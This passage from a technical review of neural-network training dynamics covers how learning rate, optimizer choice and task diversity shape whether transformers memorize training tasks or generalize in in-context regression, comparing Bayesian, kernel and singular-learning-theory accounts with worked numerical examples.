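A large learning rate can change the order in which a network learns patterns. Li, Wei and Ma (2019), in *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate*, constructed data with two types of pattern. The first type needs only a simple linear rule but is noisy, so learning it well takes many examples. The second type needs a more complicated rule but only a few examples.

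With a small learning rate, the network soon memorizes the patterns that follow a complicated rule. Examples that also contain patterns following a simple rule then have little loss left, so the network learns the simple rule mainly from the remaining examples, which are too few. With a large initial rate, noisy steps prevent the network from fitting the complicated rule until the rate drops, so it first learns the simple rule from all the examples. Li, Wei and Ma proved this for a two-layer network. They also added small, easily memorized patches to photographs. Networks with a small initial rate relied on the patches early and did worse on unmodified photographs, while those with a large initial rate ignored the patches until the rate dropped.

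*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports that large learning rates also make networks more robust to spurious features. It cites earlier work that suggests a possible mechanism, in which the loss becomes more sharply curved during training in the directions that represent such features, eventually leading the network to give them less weight.

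On modular addition, the learning rate has clearer effects on timing and stability than on the algorithm. The maps that Liu and colleagues drew, with learning rate on one axis, also sorted networks by when they generalized. Wang recorded when accuracy on unseen sums first reached 95%, and when it reached that level for good:

| Learning rate | AdamW: first reached | AdamW: for good | Muon: first reached | Muon: for good |
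|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 6,750 steps | 7,633 | 5,481 | 5,481 |
| 0.001 | 2,381 | 6,044 | 1,856 | 4,744 |
| 0.003 | 838 | 7,769 | 881 | 6,631 |

Each entry averages four seeds, except for AdamW at the lowest learning rate, where only three networks reached 95% accuracy. Raising the rate tenfold made AdamW reach this threshold eight times sooner, but its accuracy did not settle any sooner. An experimenter who stopped training when a network first reached 95% would miss the later collapses in accuracy. Circuit size hardly changed with the learning rate. In "Grokking Can Be Steered", the effective number of units in networks trained with Adam stayed between 136 and 160 across a tenfold range of learning rates and two strengths of weight decay.

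In matrix reconstruction, by contrast, the learning rate affected the solution. Muon recovered the true matrix well at its best learning rate but poorly at the rate that fitted the measurements fastest. This may explain why Muon looks biased towards simple solutions in Singh's experiment but not in Dragutinović and colleagues' experiment. Sign descent with momentum, one of the affected optimizers, recovered the matrix almost perfectly when the learning rate fell slowly enough, so the schedule can overcome a difference between optimizers.

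### Whether tuning removes the differences

Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that researchers should choose and design optimizers based on which solutions the optimizers favour, as they already do with architectures. Judging optimizers by speed makes sense when the loss has a single minimum, but a neural network's loss has many, and the path of training determines which one the network reaches.

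In one example, small networks were trained on three scrambled versions of a digit-recognition task, one after another. Networks trained with Shampoo, an optimizer that takes account of how weights interact, forgot less of the earlier versions than those trained with SGD or AdamW, and their internal representations varied in fewer directions. Each optimizer was tuned separately. In a related experiment, lowering Adam's learning rate did not eliminate its greater forgetting. The researchers present these cases as illustrations, not as a systematic comparison.

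Others attribute many reported differences between optimizers to poor tuning. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) found that a poor setting for one optimizer can easily flip rankings by loss. Giving every optimizer the same settings does not solve this, because the best strength of weight decay varies greatly between them. This objection is strong against claims about speed, including those about grokking, but weaker against claims about what networks learn, because two optimizers can reach the same loss with different functions.

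Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026), in *Same Error, Different Function*, tested that possibility by forecasting how much share prices would fluctuate the next day. They combined four architectures with SGD, Adam and Muon, tuned the learning rate and weight decay for every combination, and trained each with 13 seeds. Average errors on 564,795 test cases ranged only from 0.575 to 0.591, and 59 of the 66 pairs of combinations had no statistically significant difference in error.

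Changing the optimizer affected the predictions more than the size of the errors. In a further set of runs, the compared networks started with the same weights and saw the data in the same order. In 11 of 12 comparisons, changing the optimizer changed the predictions 1.3 to 7.8 times as much as repeating the training with either optimizer did. The predictions typically differed by 5% to 17% of the usual forecast error, while the sizes of the errors differed by less than 0.7% of it. The networks also used the past differently. In one recurrent architecture, networks trained with Adam relied more on recent days, while those trained with Muon relied more on a band of days further back.

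After tuning, the networks therefore had equal errors but had learned different functions. But each optimizer had its own learning rate and weight decay, so the update rule may not be the only cause of the difference. The task also leaves a lot of room for the networks' functions to differ, since a simple linear formula had a lower average error than any of the networks.

Singh's experiments avoid the first problem because they used no weight decay. On four satellite-type images with many colour bands, lowering the learning rate brought Adam's solution closer to gradient descent's, but only up to a point. The remaining distance was 500 to 6,000 times the distance between two gradient-descent runs with different learning rates.

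## Task diversity in in-context regression

Some training conditions concern the variety of the data rather than its amount or the network. In the regression task of Raventós and colleagues, every prompt has new inputs and noise, and only the hidden vectors that define the tasks repeat. An experimenter can therefore change the number of distinct tasks, M, without changing the number of prompts. Both candidate algorithms have exact formulas, so the distance between a network's predictions and those of each algorithm can serve as an order parameter.

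### The two predictors

The standard version uses eight dimensions and up to 16 examples. The target is y = w·x plus noise with variance σ² = 0.25. The entries of the hidden vector w and of each input x are drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The hidden vectors used in training are w₁, …, w_M.

Both predictors estimate w from the pairs so far and multiply the estimate by the new input. Let Eᵢ be the sum of the squared errors that wᵢ would make on those pairs. The memorizing predictor, which the paper calls dMMSE, estimates

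ŵ = Σ pᵢwᵢ, where pᵢ = exp(−Eᵢ/2σ²) / Σₗ exp(−Eₗ/2σ²)

The generalizing predictor is ridge regression:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

Here the rows of X are the inputs so far, y lists their targets, and I is the identity matrix.

In one dimension, w is a slope. Suppose the training slopes are +1 and −1, and the prompt contains the single pair x = 1, y = 0.5. The squared errors are 0.25 for the slope +1 and 2.25 for the slope −1, so the memorizing predictor gives them weights of 0.982 and 0.018. It estimates a slope of 0.982 − 0.018 ≈ 0.96, while ridge regression estimates 0.5/(1 + 0.25) = 0.40.

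If the true slope is 0.5, more examples improve only the ridge regression estimate. After 16 identical pairs, that estimate is 0.49, while the memorizing predictor assigns nearly all probability to a slope of 1.

### The threshold

The main network was a transformer with eight layers and a width of 128, trained for 500,000 steps with 256 prompts per step. With up to about 64 tasks, it performed like the memorizing predictor, which is very good on the training tasks and poor on new ones. As the number of tasks increased further, it gradually approached ridge regression, though much faster than the memorizing predictor does.

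Raventós and colleagues then doubled and quadrupled the number of prompts per step. With between 2¹⁰ and 2¹⁴ tasks (1,024 to 16,384), the extra data moved the network away from ridge regression and toward the memorizing predictor. With 2¹⁵ tasks or more, it moved the network closer to ridge regression, even though the memorizing predictor has the lowest possible training loss. The effect reversed at the same number of tasks when they doubled the number of steps instead of the batch size.

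The researchers define the task diversity threshold as the point where the effect of more data reverses. For any fixed amount of data, the change from one predictor to the other is smooth, so their claim of a sharp transition is an extrapolation from this reversal. If more data keeps widening the difference between networks on either side of the threshold, the change should become steeper, and turn into a jump when the number of prompts per task is infinite.

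To check that the networks above the threshold were not simply undertrained, they trained a smaller transformer, with four layers and a width of 64, for up to 2 million steps. Its threshold was between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks and did not move with eight times the original data. When there were few tasks, the network first approached ridge regression and then turned back towards the memorizing predictor. The turning point t* followed

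t* ∝ M^0.47

for up to 2¹⁰ tasks. By this law, going from 2¹⁰ to 2¹² tasks should delay the turn less than twofold. Instead, networks with more than 2¹⁰ tasks kept approaching ridge regression until training ended. The break therefore comes slightly below the threshold that the data-doubling method gives.

This is good evidence that learning proceeds differently above and below the threshold, but it doesn't establish that networks above it would never shift to the memorizing solution. The learning rate fell to zero by the last step, which could hide a late shift. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) argues that with many tasks, the memorizing solution has only slightly lower loss and is much more complex, so training would favour it only after a very large number of examples.

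Raventós and colleagues also averaged the weights of a network trained on M tasks with those of a network that received a new task in every prompt, and measured how much worse the averaged network performed than the two originals. For the small transformer, the drop in performance was small from about 2¹³ tasks upward and large below that. Networks trained on many tasks had therefore reached the same region of the loss landscape as those trained on unlimited tasks.

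### What moves the threshold

Increasing weight decay over three orders of magnitude steadily lowered the threshold, so the networks needed fewer tasks to stop moving towards the memorizing predictor. However, they also matched ridge regression less closely. The transition also occurs without weight decay, and Raventós and colleagues suspect that some implicit bias of training has a similar effect.

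Making the small transformer wider or deeper instead raised its task diversity threshold, as expected if a larger network can store a longer list of tasks. Widening the main transformer did not change the threshold, so capacity seems to matter only up to a point.

For the dimension of the task, they used a larger transformer with 12 layers and a width of 256. They gave it twice as many examples as dimensions and kept the ratio of signal to noise constant:

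| Dimensions | Approximate threshold | Tasks per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2¹⁴ | 2,048 |
| 16 | 2¹⁵ | 2,048 |
| 32 | 2¹⁶ | 2,048 |

The threshold is roughly proportional to the dimension, though three values rounded to powers of two cannot establish an exact relationship. The memorizing predictor scales much worse, because its list has to cover a space whose volume grows exponentially with dimension. With 2²⁰ tasks, the network stayed close to ridge regression at every dimension, while the memorizing predictor moved further from it as the dimension rose.

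The threshold does not depend on a bell-shaped distribution of tasks. When the entries of w came from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, ridge regression was no longer the best predictor for new tasks. The researchers therefore used a network trained on unlimited tasks as the standard, and again found a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports that task diversity also has this effect outside regression, on sequences of balls drawn from urns.

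### Blurred memories and the word "non-Bayesian"

A network might approach ridge regression only because it cannot store thousands of vectors precisely. Raventós and colleagues modelled this by replacing each vector with a narrow bell-shaped distribution centred on it. In the one-dimensional example, distributions with variance 0.25 around +1 and −1 change the estimate from 0.96 to 0.63, which is closer to ridge regression's 0.40. Very wide distributions overshoot because they allow slopes that are far too large.

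They chose the cloud width that worked best on new tasks, which gave the blurred predictor an advantage that no network has in training. With 2¹³ or more tasks, the transformer still did better on new tasks than the blurred predictor, so uniform blurring cannot explain its performance. The test does not rule out every kind of imperfect memory, since a network could store some tasks well and others not at all, as Gibson and colleagues observed with Markov chains.

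Interpolation between tasks gave a similar result. The researchers took pairs of training vectors and tested the network on vectors between them, which are far from any training vector. With 2⁵ tasks, the network did as badly at the midpoint as the memorizing predictor. With 2¹⁰ tasks, it did better than that predictor but worse than ridge regression. With 2¹⁵ tasks, it matched ridge regression.

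The term "non-Bayesian" in the paper's title can mislead, because here it means "not Bayesian with respect to the training tasks". A Bayesian predictor starts from a prior, a probability for each possible task, and updates it with the examples. Ridge regression does this with a bell-shaped prior over all vectors. The network departs from the prior that matches its training data, which gives probability 1/M to each listed vector and zero to everything else.

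### A solvable model with linear attention

Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, derived a transition of this kind mathematically. Their model is a single attention layer without the softmax function. Apart from one minor term, it predicts the target of a new input x from ℓ examples as

ŷ = x · Γ((1/ℓ) Σ yᵢxᵢ)

where Γ is a matrix that the model learns. The method works because the inputs are spread evenly over all directions, so the average of yᵢxᵢ points roughly along the hidden vector. The output depends linearly on Γ, so training is itself a regression problem, and its result has a formula.

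The formula is exact when the dimension d, the number of tasks M, the number of examples ℓ and the number n of training prompts all go to infinity with M/d, ℓ/d and n/d² constant. Some steps of the derivation are heuristic, but simulations agree with them. The order parameter is the model's error on new tasks minus its error on training tasks, which is zero for ridge regression. Write κ for M/d and ρ for the variance of the noise. When ℓ/d and n/d² are both very large, with n/d² equal to c times ℓ/d, the gap is

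(1 − κ)(1 + cρ/(1 + ρ)) if κ < 1, and 0 if κ > 1

Fewer than d task vectors cannot span d dimensions, so the training tasks give no information about a share 1 − κ of the directions. A new task has, on average, that share of its squared length in those directions, which explains the main factor. At κ = 1, there are as many tasks as dimensions and no direction is missing. The gap reaches zero there without a jump, but its slope changes abruptly, so the transition is sharp in the stated limit. With shorter prompts, the slope changes gradually and the gap eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/κ. The memorizing predictor would need a number of tasks exponential in d to close the gap.

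Lu and colleagues also trained transformers with softmax attention and ordinary layers in 20, 40 and 80 dimensions. The three curves nearly coincided when plotted against M/d, and the gap approached zero even before M/d reached 1.

Lu and colleagues' theory correctly predicts a threshold proportional to dimension, but puts it at one task per dimension, while Raventós and colleagues found about 2,048 tasks per dimension. One reason is that the two thresholds measure different things. The performance gap between new and familiar tasks can become small at a much lower task diversity than is needed to stop further training from pulling a network towards memorizing its training tasks. The training also differed, since Lu and colleagues repeated a fixed set of prompts until the error converged. A more basic reason is that linear attention cannot represent the memorizing predictor at all. At low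 diversity, the model lacks knowledge of some directions in task space, rather than looking up stored tasks.

Even in this model, more training tasks do not always help. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory to training tasks that vary more in some directions than in others. Extra training tasks lowered the error when the test tasks varied in the same way, but could raise it when the test tasks lay along directions in which the training tasks hardly varied. The model's estimate from a short prompt is noisy, so it probably learns to discount such directions, and does so more accurately with more tasks. The paper's measure of alignment between training and test tasks also predicted the errors of nonlinear transformers.

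### The number of tasks or the shape of the list

Turnbull and Simon (2026) argue in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* that the number of tasks matters only indirectly. Their theory concerns kernel regression, which, like a network in the lazy regime, learns a weighted combination of fixed features. Kernel regression learns the simple parts of a function before the complicated ones. Here that function is the memorizing predictor, and they show that its simple part is approximately ridge regression.

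The one-dimensional example shows why. For the slopes +1 and −1 and one example at x = 1, the memorizing estimate is tanh(4y), an S-shaped curve. If a model can only multiply y by a constant, the constant with the smallest average error on these two slopes is 0.8, which turns y = 0.5 into 0.40. This is the ridge estimate, even though the model was trained on only two slopes. The best constant depends only on the mean and variance of the slopes, which are 0 and 1 for this pair, just as for the bell-shaped distribution. The curvature that lets a model memorize comes from higher-order statistics, such as the average fourth power, which is 1 for the two slopes and 3 for the bell curve.

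In more dimensions, the useful part is the sum of yᵢxᵢ multiplied by the new input, as in linear attention. This product only roughly matches ridge regression when prompts are short. By Turnbull and Simon's formula, it recovers on average 64% (16/25) of the hidden vector from 16 examples in eight dimensions. A more complicated term adds about another 21%.

If this account is right, training on a short list of tasks should be enough for a network to solve new ones, as long as the list's statistics resemble those of the bell-shaped distribution. Turnbull and Simon trained a network with fixed random features on four tasks in three dimensions. The task vectors had mean zero and equal variance in every direction, which puts them at the corners of a regular tetrahedron. The network solved new tasks almost perfectly and had not memorized the four after 10⁹ prompts.

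They also trained 12-layer transformers on lists of 256 tasks in eight dimensions, far below the threshold of 2¹⁴. All the lists had mean zero and equal variances. With an ordinary random list, the network approached ridge regression and then memorized the tasks. With a symmetric list whose excess fourth-order statistics were reduced to 30%, it started to memorize later. With a symmetric list that had this excess removed completely, it stayed near ridge regression throughout training. The comparison between the two symmetric lists is the cleanest, because the random list also differed in symmetry.

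This experiment is strong evidence that M is not the fundamental variable. A longer random list resembles the underlying distribution more closely, and this resemblance may be what delays memorization. But Turnbull and Simon did not measure how the threshold moves for their constructed lists. Also, any finite list differs from a bell-shaped distribution in some higher-order statistic that a network could eventually learn.

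The results also show that a network can generalize to new tasks without changing its features. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) likewise found that training on more tasks narrowed the performance gap between familiar and new tasks, whether the model's features were fixed or learned. The fixed-feature model became less accurate on its training tasks, while the feature-learning model mainly improved on new ones.

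### Similarity between tasks

Training tasks can be numerous but still similar to one another. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) varied the similarity of the tasks separately from their number. Their hidden vectors had ten entries and length 1, so each was a point on a sphere. The training vectors all came from a cap, the part of the sphere within an angle φ of a fixed pole. The cap covers half the sphere when φ is 90° and all of it when φ is 180°.

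The researchers first trained 12 transformers, varying the cap's angle in steps of 15° and drawing a new vector from the cap for every prompt. With caps up to about 120°, the networks did well on new vectors inside the cap and worse on those outside it. Above 120°, they did about equally well everywhere, including at the opposite pole. With noise of variance 0.25, the change came at about 135°. To locate the transition, the researchers used an order parameter that falls sharply there: the spread of a network's errors across test angles, divided by their average.

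These networks also departed from the Bayesian predictor for their training data. A predictor that gives zero probability to vectors outside the cap can at best choose the nearest vector inside it. With a cap of 120° and a true vector at the opposite pole, the nearest one is 60° away, which gives an average squared error of 1. The transformers' error was far lower. When the prompt contained few examples, transformers trained on narrow caps beat ordinary least squares inside the cap, because their training had already narrowed down where the vector could be.

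For a map with both kinds of diversity, Goddard and colleagues trained 480 models, four for each combination of 12 angles and 10 list lengths from 2² to 2¹¹ tasks. They found three phases:

| Training tasks | New tasks inside the cap | Tasks near the opposite pole |
|---|---|---|
| Few | high error | high error |
| Many, from a narrow cap | low error | high error |
| Many, from a wide cap | low error | low error |

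The boundaries are partly diagonal, so the two conditions interact. A wider cap needs more tasks, probably because the same number of tasks is spread more thinly across it. The map applies a fixed cut-off to the error averaged over four runs, so it cannot show whether networks near a boundary blend two solutions or differ from run to run.

Unlike the threshold in the number of tasks, the critical angle stayed near 120° when the researchers changed the dimension or used two, three or ten layers, although they varied the angle in 15° steps and could have missed smaller shifts. Near-complete coverage of the sphere can't explain the transition, because it came at about the same angle in ten dimensions, where a 120° cap covers about 94% of the sphere, as in three, where it covers only 75%. The critical angle does vary with the task. It was about 135° for a classification task, and either 60° or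 135° for a nonlinear regression, depending on how the researchers drew the parameters.

In *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) seek a theory of such results. They distinguish the number of tasks of one kind from the number of kinds, and model each kind as a subspace, such as a plane within a larger space. They prove that linear attention trained on several subspaces also solves tasks in any direction that combines directions from those subspaces, even if no training task pointed that way, but fails outside their span. For example, if the training tasks lie in the floor and one wall of a room, the model can handle every direction in the room. They also show that training is faster on several subspaces that share some directions than on a single distribution over the whole span.

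This explains how a network can solve tasks from a region it never saw, but not why the transition comes at 120°, because even a 15° cap contains vectors that span all ten dimensions. Differences in how strongly the tasks vary along each direction cannot explain the 120° transition either. A half-sphere has the same average squares and products of coordinates as the full sphere, because w and −w contribute equally, yet networks trained on a half-sphere still specialized.

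## Loss and complexity as predictors of the learned strategy

For any finite list of tasks, the memorizing predictor has the lowest possible training loss, yet networks sometimes learn the generalizing one. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, by Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, proposes that this happens because the generalizing predictor is simpler. Although it fits the training data less well, training favours it until enough evidence has built up against it. The paper turns this idea into a formula for a network's predictions at any point in training.

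### A weighted average of two predictors

The formula treats training as Bayesian inference over two hypotheses, memorizing and generalizing. Each hypothesis is itself a Bayesian predictor, so Wurgaft and colleagues call the model hierarchical. The network's prediction is

p · (memorizing prediction) + (1 − p) · (generalizing prediction), where p = 1/(1 + e^(−η))

Here η is the log odds of memorizing. At η = 0 the two predictors have equal weight. With N training steps and M tasks,

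η = γ N^(1−α) · ΔL − ΔK

ΔL is the generalizing predictor's average loss on training sequences minus the memorizing predictor's. It shrinks as M grows, because a longer list of tasks resembles more closely the distribution it came from. The complexity term is

ΔK = ln 2 · (K_mem^β − K_gen^β)

where K_mem and K_gen are the lengths, in bits, of the shortest programs that compute the two predictors. K_mem grows with M because the program has to contain the list. The constants α, β and γ come from fitting the formula to trained networks.

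The loss term measures the evidence for a predictor. An ideal Bayesian learner would use every training example fully, so this evidence would grow in proportion to the number of examples, N. Real networks are less efficient, and their loss usually approaches its final value as a power law, with a remaining excess proportional to 1/N^α. Summing this excess over N steps gives a total proportional to N^(1−α), which Wurgaft and colleagues use as a heuristic for the effective number of examples. The complexity term comes from a prior that favors simpler predictors by giving each one a probability proportional to 2^(−K^β), where K is the predictor's complexity.

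Early in training the loss term is small, η is negative and the network generalizes. Setting η to zero gives the crossover time, when the two predictors have equal weight:

N* = (ΔK / (γ ΔL))^(1/(1−α))

The following invented numbers use α = 0.5 and γ = 1, so N* is the square of ΔK/ΔL:

| Tasks | ΔK | ΔL | Crossover step N* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10 | 0.4 | 625 |
| 64 | 20 | 0.2 | 10,000 |
| 256 | 40 | 0.1 | 160,000 |

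Each time the number of tasks grows fourfold, the crossover comes 16 times later. This is because memorizing becomes more complex and its advantage in loss shrinks, and both changes have a larger effect because evidence grows more slowly than N. If the loss gap had stayed at 0.4, or if evidence had grown in proportion to N, the crossover time would only have quadrupled. The crossover is fairly quick. With 64 tasks, p rises from 0.12 at step 8,100 to 0.88 at step 12,100.

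*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) applies the same discount to evidence within a prompt, where N is the number of examples. The model's behaviour follows an S-shaped curve in N^(1−α).

### The test on 72 maps

Wurgaft and colleagues trained small transformers on three tasks. The first was the in-context regression described in the previous section. In the second, the network saw balls drawn from an urn and predicted the next colour. The memorizing predictor compares the draws with the urns used in training, while the generalizing one counts each colour and adds one to every count. The third task was classification, in which the network labelled a noisy copy of an item that also appeared in the prompt. It could recall the label from training or copy it from the prompt.

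They drew 72 maps, each from 11 training runs with 4 to 4,096 tasks. The maps differed in prompt length, task dimension and the width of the network's inner layers. They fitted only three parameters per map, α, β and γ, whereas an earlier method that fits the weight p separately at every point would often need more than 900.

They also measured each network's relative distance, an order parameter that is 0 if the network matches the generalizing predictor and 1 if it matches the memorizing one. They did not use this measurement in the fitting.

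| Task | Match with the network's predictions | Correlation between p and relative distance |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0.97 (share of variance explained) | 0.99 |
| Classification | 0.92 (agreement) | 0.98 |
| Urns | 0.97 (rank correlation) | 0.99 |

The last column is the more demanding test because a weighted average of the two predictors can match a network's predictions fairly well even with the wrong weights. The two often give similar answers, especially after many examples.

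Wurgaft and colleagues validated the formula on a held-out 20% of the combinations of training time and number of tasks. A held-out point could come from a run whose other checkpoints were used in the fit, so the test shows that the formula can interpolate between fitted points but is weaker evidence that it can predict a new run. Both exponents were necessary, because without α the formula predicted memorization much too early, and without β it penalized complexity far too heavily.

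The crossover formula was tested by training networks on the urn task for up to 2 million steps with 256 tasks and up to 10 million with 512. The crossover time grew faster than the number of tasks, as predicted, but in the two longest runs the crossover came later than the formula predicted. Raventós and colleagues had found slower-than-proportional growth in regression, but they timed the point where a network starts to turn away from ridge regression, which comes before the halfway point.

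### Measuring complexity by file size

No algorithm can compute the length of the shortest program in general, so Wurgaft and colleagues estimated it by compressing the Python code for each predictor, together with any stored list of tasks. They tried four compression programs and used the size of the smallest file. Random numbers hardly compress, so K_mem is roughly proportional to the length of the list. At 32 bits per number, 1,024 tasks in eight dimensions take up 262,144 bits. The loss term would have to reach about 182,000 before the network memorized them if β = 1, but only about 355 if β = 0.5.

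Wider networks memorized longer lists, and the fitted β fell exponentially with the width of the inner layers. Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that the complexity penalty may be smaller in larger models. In the example, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.45 nearly halves the penalty. Their conclusion agrees with the higher threshold that Raventós and colleagues found when they widened their small transformer. However, β was fitted to networks of each width, so the formula doesn't explain why width has this effect.

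A program's compressed file size is a crude guide to how hard it is for a transformer to compute. In three classification maps with 16-dimensional items, the networks memorized short lists even though doing so hardly lowered the loss. Memorizing a few items was apparently much easier for them than copying a label from the prompt, but the programs for the two strategies compressed to about the same size. For these maps, the researchers multiplied the code size of the generalizing predictor by five, which improved the fit but added another adjustable parameter.

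The formula also requires the right candidate strategies to be specified in advance. It covers only two strategies, and it does not apply at the very start of training, when a network may just predict the average answer. For the Markov-chain task, Gibson and colleagues defined four predictors, and even their ranking by training loss changes with the number of training chains. The memorizing predictor that uses single-state frequencies has a lower loss than the generalizing one that uses pairs of states when there are few chains, but a higher loss when there are many.

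Wurgaft and colleagues fitted and tested the formula only on sequences from the training tasks. How well it matches the network's behavior on new tasks remains untested, and that match matters most for generalization because memorizing does the most harm on new tasks.

### The dispute over the threshold

The formula has no threshold of the kind that Raventós and colleagues proposed. For any finite list, the memorizing predictor has some advantage in loss, however small, so N* is finite and every network should eventually memorize, though this may take too long to observe.

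Wurgaft and colleagues say their regression experiments refute the earlier claim that, above the threshold, more training only brings a network closer to ridge regression. With 256 and 512 tasks, their networks moved closer to both ridge regression and the memorizing predictor during training, but approached the memorizing predictor faster. Suppose the two predictors are a distance of 1 apart, and a network's distance from ridge regression falls from 0.5 to 0.45 while its distance from the memorizing predictor falls from 1 to 0.75. Its relative distance then rises from 0.25 to 0.35, even though it has moved closer to ridge regression.

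Both groups' observations can therefore be correct. They disagree about what would happen with longer training, and the new experiments do not settle this. The networks in these experiments kept generalizing for 100,000 steps, but that does not show that they were above the threshold, which Raventós and colleagues defined by the effect of adding more data. The noise was also eight times weaker than in the original experiments, and the threshold may depend on the noise level.

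The learning-rate schedule also affects which strategy a network ends up with, but the formula has no term for it. According to the formula, p should keep rising towards 1, but networks trained at a constant learning rate often stalled partway. Lowering the rate gradually, known as annealing, brought some of them closer to the predicted curve. Wurgaft and colleagues compare this to slow cooling in physics, which helps a system settle into its lowest-energy state. In regression, annealing had this effect when the rate warmed up over 500 steps but not over 5,000, and some networks stalled again with longer training.

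### Counting effective parameters

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues explain the same change in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* with a different measure of complexity, the local learning coefficient. This is roughly a count of the parameters that matter near a given solution. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics for models in which many settings of the weights give the same function.

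Suppose a model has two weights and its loss rises as w₁² + w₂² around the best solution. The region where the loss is below a small value ε is a disc whose area is proportional to ε. If the loss rises only as w₁², the second weight can change freely, and the region is a strip whose area is proportional to ε^(1/2). The exponent of ε is the local learning coefficient, which is 1 in the first case and ½ in the second. A lower coefficient means a larger share of nearby weights work almost as well as the best solution, so random nudges raise the loss less.

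For a Bayesian learner with n examples, the log odds of memorizing are approximately

n · Δℓ − Δλ · ln n

where Δℓ is the memorizing solution's advantage in loss and Δλ is its extra complexity, measured by the coefficient. In Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, the penalty is fixed and the evidence grows slowly. Here the evidence grows in proportion to n and the penalty grows slowly. The loss term wins eventually in both. If Δλ is 20 and Δℓ is 0.01, the two solutions are equally likely at about 20,000 examples. Halving the advantage in loss moves this point to about 43,000.

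Carroll and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters on lists of up to 32,768 tasks, starting every network from the same weights. Networks trained on 128 tasks or fewer ended close to the memorizing predictor, and those trained on 362 or more ended close to ridge regression. For networks trained on 16 to 128 tasks, the error on new tasks first fell and then rose, with the lowest error at about 2,600 steps for 16 tasks and 14,700 steps for 128.

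The researchers then estimated the coefficient of each fully trained network by sampling weights near the final ones and recording how much the loss increased. Among the networks that memorized, the coefficient rose with the number of tasks and passed the value for ridge regression at around the list length where networks began to generalize first and memorize later. The gap in loss between the two ideal predictors shrank at the same time, and both trends fit the explanation.

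The estimates are less clear for longer task lists. Above 32 tasks the coefficient stopped rising, possibly because the networks had memorized their tasks only approximately. Above the threshold no network memorized, so there was no memorizing solution to measure. File size can be calculated in advance for an ideal predictor, but the coefficient can only be measured on an actual network. The account therefore explains the order of events but does not predict their timing. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, 2025) links the two measures by showing that the coefficient helps determine how far a network can be compressed, but this result is about the network's weights, not a Python program that makes the same predictions.

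Carroll and colleagues reached no firm conclusion about what causes the threshold. Bayesian inference always favors the solution with lower loss eventually, but networks trained on 362 or more tasks never moved away from ridge regression. The researchers considered limited capacity, and smaller networks did have slightly lower thresholds. Too little training is another possibility, but near the threshold the error on new tasks was lowest at about step 30,000 of 150,000. The networks may also have lost their ability to change. The coefficient fell in all of them late in training, and earlier work on similar networks had linked such a fall to many weights collapsing to zero. Or gradient descent may not behave like Bayesian inference. The researchers also kept the learning rate constant after its warm-up, so their networks may have stalled as Wurgaft and colleagues' did.

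This trade-off also does not explain grokking, in which a network moves from a complex solution to a simpler one. When both solutions fit the training data equally well, the formula favours the simpler one from the start. Carroll and colleagues suggest that smaller terms they left out of the formula could account for such cases.

### Generalizing as an unfinished fit

Turnbull and Simon derive the same sequence of events without assuming two competing solutions or fitting anything to a training run. Their fixed-feature kernel model generalizes because it learns the simple part of the memorizing predictor before the rest.

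The model begins with the average of the training tasks, then adds a term that approximates ridge regression. Later terms multiply several y values together and help only with the training tasks.

The one-dimensional example with slopes +1 and −1 shows the step from generalizing to memorizing. For a single pair at x = 1, the ridge estimate is 0.8y. If the model can also use y³, the best estimate becomes

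1.23y − 0.20y³

At y = 0.5 this moves the estimated slope from 0.40 to 0.59, closer to the memorizing predictor's 0.96. If the slopes came from the bell-shaped distribution, the best coefficient for y³ would be exactly zero.

The predicted errors closely matched those of kernel regression on up to 50,000 prompts, with five dimensions, seven examples per prompt and 16 tasks. Memorization required far more prompts, so Turnbull and Simon also trained a network with fixed random features on a smaller problem with eight tasks. Its error on new tasks fell as the number of prompts grew from about 100,000 to a million, then rose again after about 10 million. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* also uses one theory to describe both fixed and learned features, and compares the theory's predictions with single runs on 24 to 192 tasks.

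The kernel account and the weighted average make different predictions for a partly trained network. In the one-dimensional example, a mixture with one-third weight on memorizing also gives 0.59 at y = 0.5, but at y = 0.25 the mixture gives 0.39 and the cubic formula gives 0.30. Comparing partly trained networks with both formulas would help show which describes them better.

Turnbull and Simon's transformer experiment raises a problem for file size as a measure of complexity. Their two symmetric lists contained the same number of tasks and should compress to about the same size, but the network memorized only the list with some excess fourth-order statistics. The kernel account predicts this difference, but Wurgaft and colleagues' formula could explain it only if the loss gap differed greatly between the lists.

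A model with fixed features cannot form new circuits, but it still generalizes first and memorizes later. The rise and fall of generalization is therefore not evidence for the common explanation that a generalizing circuit forms first and a memorizing circuit later displaces it. Transformers may still contain competing circuits, since they can change their features and may produce the same behaviour by a different mechanism. Turnbull and Simon's theory also covers only linear regression with inputs drawn from a bell-shaped distribution. To show that circuits compete, researchers have to look inside the network, as Gibson and colleagues did when they replaced the signals on individual connections.

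## Competing circuits and limited capacity in Markov-chain learning

Markov chains make it easier to study a network's internals, because a transformer with only two layers can either memorize the training chains or generalize to new ones. Each training sequence comes from one of M chains, each with its own probabilities of moving between states, and the network has to predict every next state without a label identifying the chain.

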